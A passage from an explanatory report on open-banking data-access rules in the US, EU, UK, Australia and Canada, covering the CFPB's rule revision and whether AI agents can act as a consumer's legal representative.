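The CFPB had reopened the rule in August 2025 with its notice *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025), asking who can act as a consumer's representative, whether banks may charge, and whether the rule did enough for security and privacy. It received more than 13,900 responses. Orrick's *The CFPB’s PFDR Rule Revisited* (2025) found them deeply divided on all of these questions.

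In November 2025 the bureau was planning a quicker procedure for revising its open banking rule because it expected to run out of money early the next year, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Likely to Take Quicker Route in Revising Open Banking Rule* (2025). After losing a court fight over its funding and receiving $145 million, it returned to the usual process of proposing a rule and inviting comments, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Returns to Full Open-Banking Rewrite After Cash Infusion* (2026).

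By the summer of 2026, the bureau intended to let banks charge after a certain number of free requests, according to the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor. The Financial Technology Association (2026) and other trade groups wrote to acting director Russell Vought in July to object. They said that large banks were "already throttling this access" and that a threshold would give them more room to do so.

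A threshold's effect would depend on what counts as a request. One update of a budgeting app might involve a request for the list of accounts, one for each account's balance and one for each account's transactions. A customer with three accounts would then use seven requests per update, so an allowance of ten a day would cover only one update. The European approach is better because it distinguishes software running in the background from a customer waiting for an answer.

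On August 6, 2026, the CFPB sent its proposal to the White House office that reviews major federal rules. The office still had it in October, according to Bloom Credit's *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026), a guide by a company that sells data-sharing software to banks. The usual 90 days for such a review ran out in early November, but the office can take longer. The text won't be public until the bureau publishes it for comment. The comment period typically lasts 60 days, and a final rule would come months after that.

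An appeals court is unlikely to settle the matter before the CFPB finishes its new rule. Both the bureau and the Financial Technology Association appealed Reeves's order, but on March 30 the Sixth Circuit put the appeals on hold until then.

### Other American proposals

New York legislators introduced a bill in March 2026 that would prohibit banks from charging for data and allow them to refuse a request only over a specific, known risk. It would cover all consumer financial products and small business accounts. Penalties would be up to $10,000 per violation, so a bank that wrongly refused 1,000 requests could in theory owe $10 million. Both versions of the bill were still in committee in October. National banks might argue that federal law prevents a state from limiting their fees.

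Consumer Finance Monitor points out that state attorneys general might try to enforce the 2024 rule, because it is still on the books and the injunction binds only the CFPB. They would have trouble doing so now because the court also postponed the compliance deadlines.

The GUARD Financial Data Act, a bill in Congress, would protect scraping. Aggregators would have to explain its risks and let customers opt out, but banks could not block a customer who had not opted out. This would stop a bank from cutting off an app to protect its own business. It would also remove much of the bank's reason to build a good interface, since customers could still give apps their passwords. The bank would also lose much of its power to limit the risks of sharing those passwords. If the final wording counted AI companies as aggregators, banks might have to admit agents that log in with the customer's password.

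### What separated the results

| Place | Who has the right of access | What happened to scraping | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Licensed companies | Became an identified fallback for payment accounts; continues for other accounts | Varies by country and bank |
| United Kingdom | Licensed companies | As in the EU | More than 15 million users in July 2025 |
| Australia | Accredited companies | Stayed legal beside the data right | 0.31 percent of bank customers at the end of 2023 |
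| Canada | Accredited companies, once the system opens | Continues | About 9 million people sharing data through passwords |
| United States | Consumers, and perhaps the companies they choose | Large banks replaced much of it by contract | 114 million accounts on the FDX standard in spring 2025 |

The European Union and the UK required a substitute interface before they restricted scraping. That sequence protected customers, whose apps would otherwise have stopped working. Australia also created a substitute, but few people used it, and scraping was allowed to continue indefinitely. A right of access therefore probably also needs an end date for the use of passwords, and that date should depend on the interface passing a test.

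Licensing helped banks because they no longer had to investigate every company themselves. It also kept out companies that couldn't afford a license, including some that would have been harmless. Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring less of companies that only read data, as PSD2 does.

Deadlines worked best when they applied to named banks and someone had the power to enforce them. The American deadlines never had this effect, because a lawsuit challenged the rule on the day the bureau issued it. The largest banks kept signing API agreements anyway. When the original April 2026 deadline arrived, American Banker reported that they were doing so to meet customer demand and end unsafe practices.

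The British and American approaches to who pays both have drawbacks. British banks paid for the standard and had to provide basic data free. This removed price as an obstacle but gave the banks little reason to offer more than the law required. American banks can charge, which may encourage them to offer more but also lets the biggest ones set the price. Jim McCarthy's compromise of free basic data and charges for extra work would suit both systems.

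These comparisons are weak evidence about any single choice. The UK could reach most customers by ordering nine banks to act, while the US has thousands of institutions. British customers could already send instant transfers, which made paying a shop from a bank account more useful. The FDX total also counts accounts, but the British figure counts users.

The American record is also the best argument against regulation, because contracts moved most connections to APIs without an enforceable rule. But the government may deserve part of the credit. The CFPB started work on its rule in 2016, the year Wells Fargo signed its agreement with Xero, and banks had reason to prefer their own terms to the bureau's. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) and the American Economic Liberties Project warned that without a durable rule, private deals would weaken competition and prolong scraping. Small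 banks' slow move to APIs supports the warning about scraping, and the Kansas City Fed's *Open Banking* still lists a lack of standardization among the barriers.

### Is an AI agent a "representative"?

The US right of access belongs to a "consumer," which the Dodd-Frank Act defines to include an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for a person. The law uses "agent" in an older sense than "AI agent" does, to mean a person or company that agrees to act for someone else, under that person's control and with a duty of loyalty. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so an AI agent that reads bank statements can't itself be a legal agent.

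The practical question is therefore whether the company that runs the AI agent can be the customer's representative. Judge Reeves reasoned that a word's meaning depends on the words listed with it. Agents and trustees, which the law lists alongside representatives, both owe loyalty to the people they serve, so a representative probably must too. He also noted that the law's legislative history mentions the section only once, in discussing consumers' access to "their own financial information."

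The Financial Technology Association relied on the dictionary definition of a representative as someone who stands for or acts on behalf of another. It also pointed out that Congress told the CFPB to promote standard, machine-readable formats. Few people read such files themselves, so this suggests Congress expected software to use the data. But it doesn't show whose software, because customers could load the files into a program on their own computers.

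Reeves's reading is plausible, though it makes "representative" nearly redundant, since someone who agrees to act loyally for a customer is often already an agent. The word could still cover people such as guardians and executors, whom a court appoints or approves. On the association's reading, any company that gets a customer's consent could claim the right, including one that mainly wants to sell the data. The 2024 rule addressed this risk by requiring companies to limit their use of the data, which seems better than excluding them all.

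Under Reeves's reading, an AI company could try to qualify by promising to put the customer first. Suppose its assistant is looking for a better savings account for someone, and one bank offers the company $100 for each new customer. A loyal representative would have to refuse the payment or get the customer's informed consent to it. A company funded by subscriptions could accept this duty more easily than one funded by advertising. Few large companies would make the promise, though, because breaking it would expose them to lawsuits.

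In its notice, the CFPB asked for the plain meaning of "representative," according to Compliance Services Group's *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025). The reported plan to let banks charge fees suggests that the bureau will keep some role for commercial companies, since banks would have nobody to charge if only consumers could request data. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) also predicts that most duties of banks and authorized companies will survive in some form. But courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so a judge could reject the new definition too.

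If the statutory right were lost, an AI assistant could still lawfully access accounts. ChatGPT, for example, could keep reading them through Plaid, because Plaid's access is based on contracts with banks. But the AI company would depend on whatever terms the banks and Plaid agreed to.

### Agents on the customer's own device

A customer who runs an agent at home may have a stronger claim to the data than a large AI company. The Ninth Circuit's August ruling treated such software as the user's tool. If a court in a banking case agreed, the customer would be the one requesting the data, and even under Reeves's reading, customers themselves have that right.

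That right is to the data, not to a particular way of collecting it. The law requires an electronic form that consumers can use, so a bank could probably comply by offering a file to download. The customer could give the agent this file instead of the bank login, which would be safer. But the file would not help an agent that needs today's balance every morning or has to make a payment.

In the EU and the UK, whether someone needs a license to read payment account data depends on whether they are providing a service. PSD2 defines an account information service as an online service that gives the customer consolidated information on one or more payment accounts. Someone who writes a program to read their own accounts provides no service to anyone else, so they shouldn't need a license.

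Under European law, whether a company needs a license depends on the service it provides. A company that sells software can reasonably argue that it doesn't provide a service that requires one if everything stays on the customer's device. That argument is much weaker if the software sends screenshots to the company's servers, where a model summarizes the customer's accounts. The design that helped Perplexity against Amazon might therefore require a license in Europe. An AI company can avoid this problem by getting the data through a licensed company.

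A license gives an agent access that it would otherwise lack. A European bank has no duty to admit an unlicensed, home-built agent that logs in as the customer, so the customer's contract with the bank matters more, including any terms on sharing the password.

EU and UK law also makes payments harder to automate. It generally requires two proofs of identity for an online bank payment, and the approval code must be tied to the exact amount and recipient. If an agent prepares a €3,000 transfer to the wrong roofer, the customer has a chance to see the name before approving it. This protection fails if the agent can read the code or press the approval button itself. The rules allow exceptions, such as small payments and payments to recipients the customer has marked as trusted.

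Regulators had settled little of this by late 2026. In January, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority began a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail finance, including AI agents that act for consumers. European negotiators agreed on the main text of their new regulation almost a year before large banks began publicly turning agents away. In the United States, the CFPB's proposal was not yet public when the first blocks were announced in October. Australia has the most direct law on software that acts for customers. A 2024 amendment to its Consumer Data Right allows accredited companies to start payments or switch providers for a customer, but the government must first choose which actions to allow, and it has prioritized simplifying the existing data right over making that choice.
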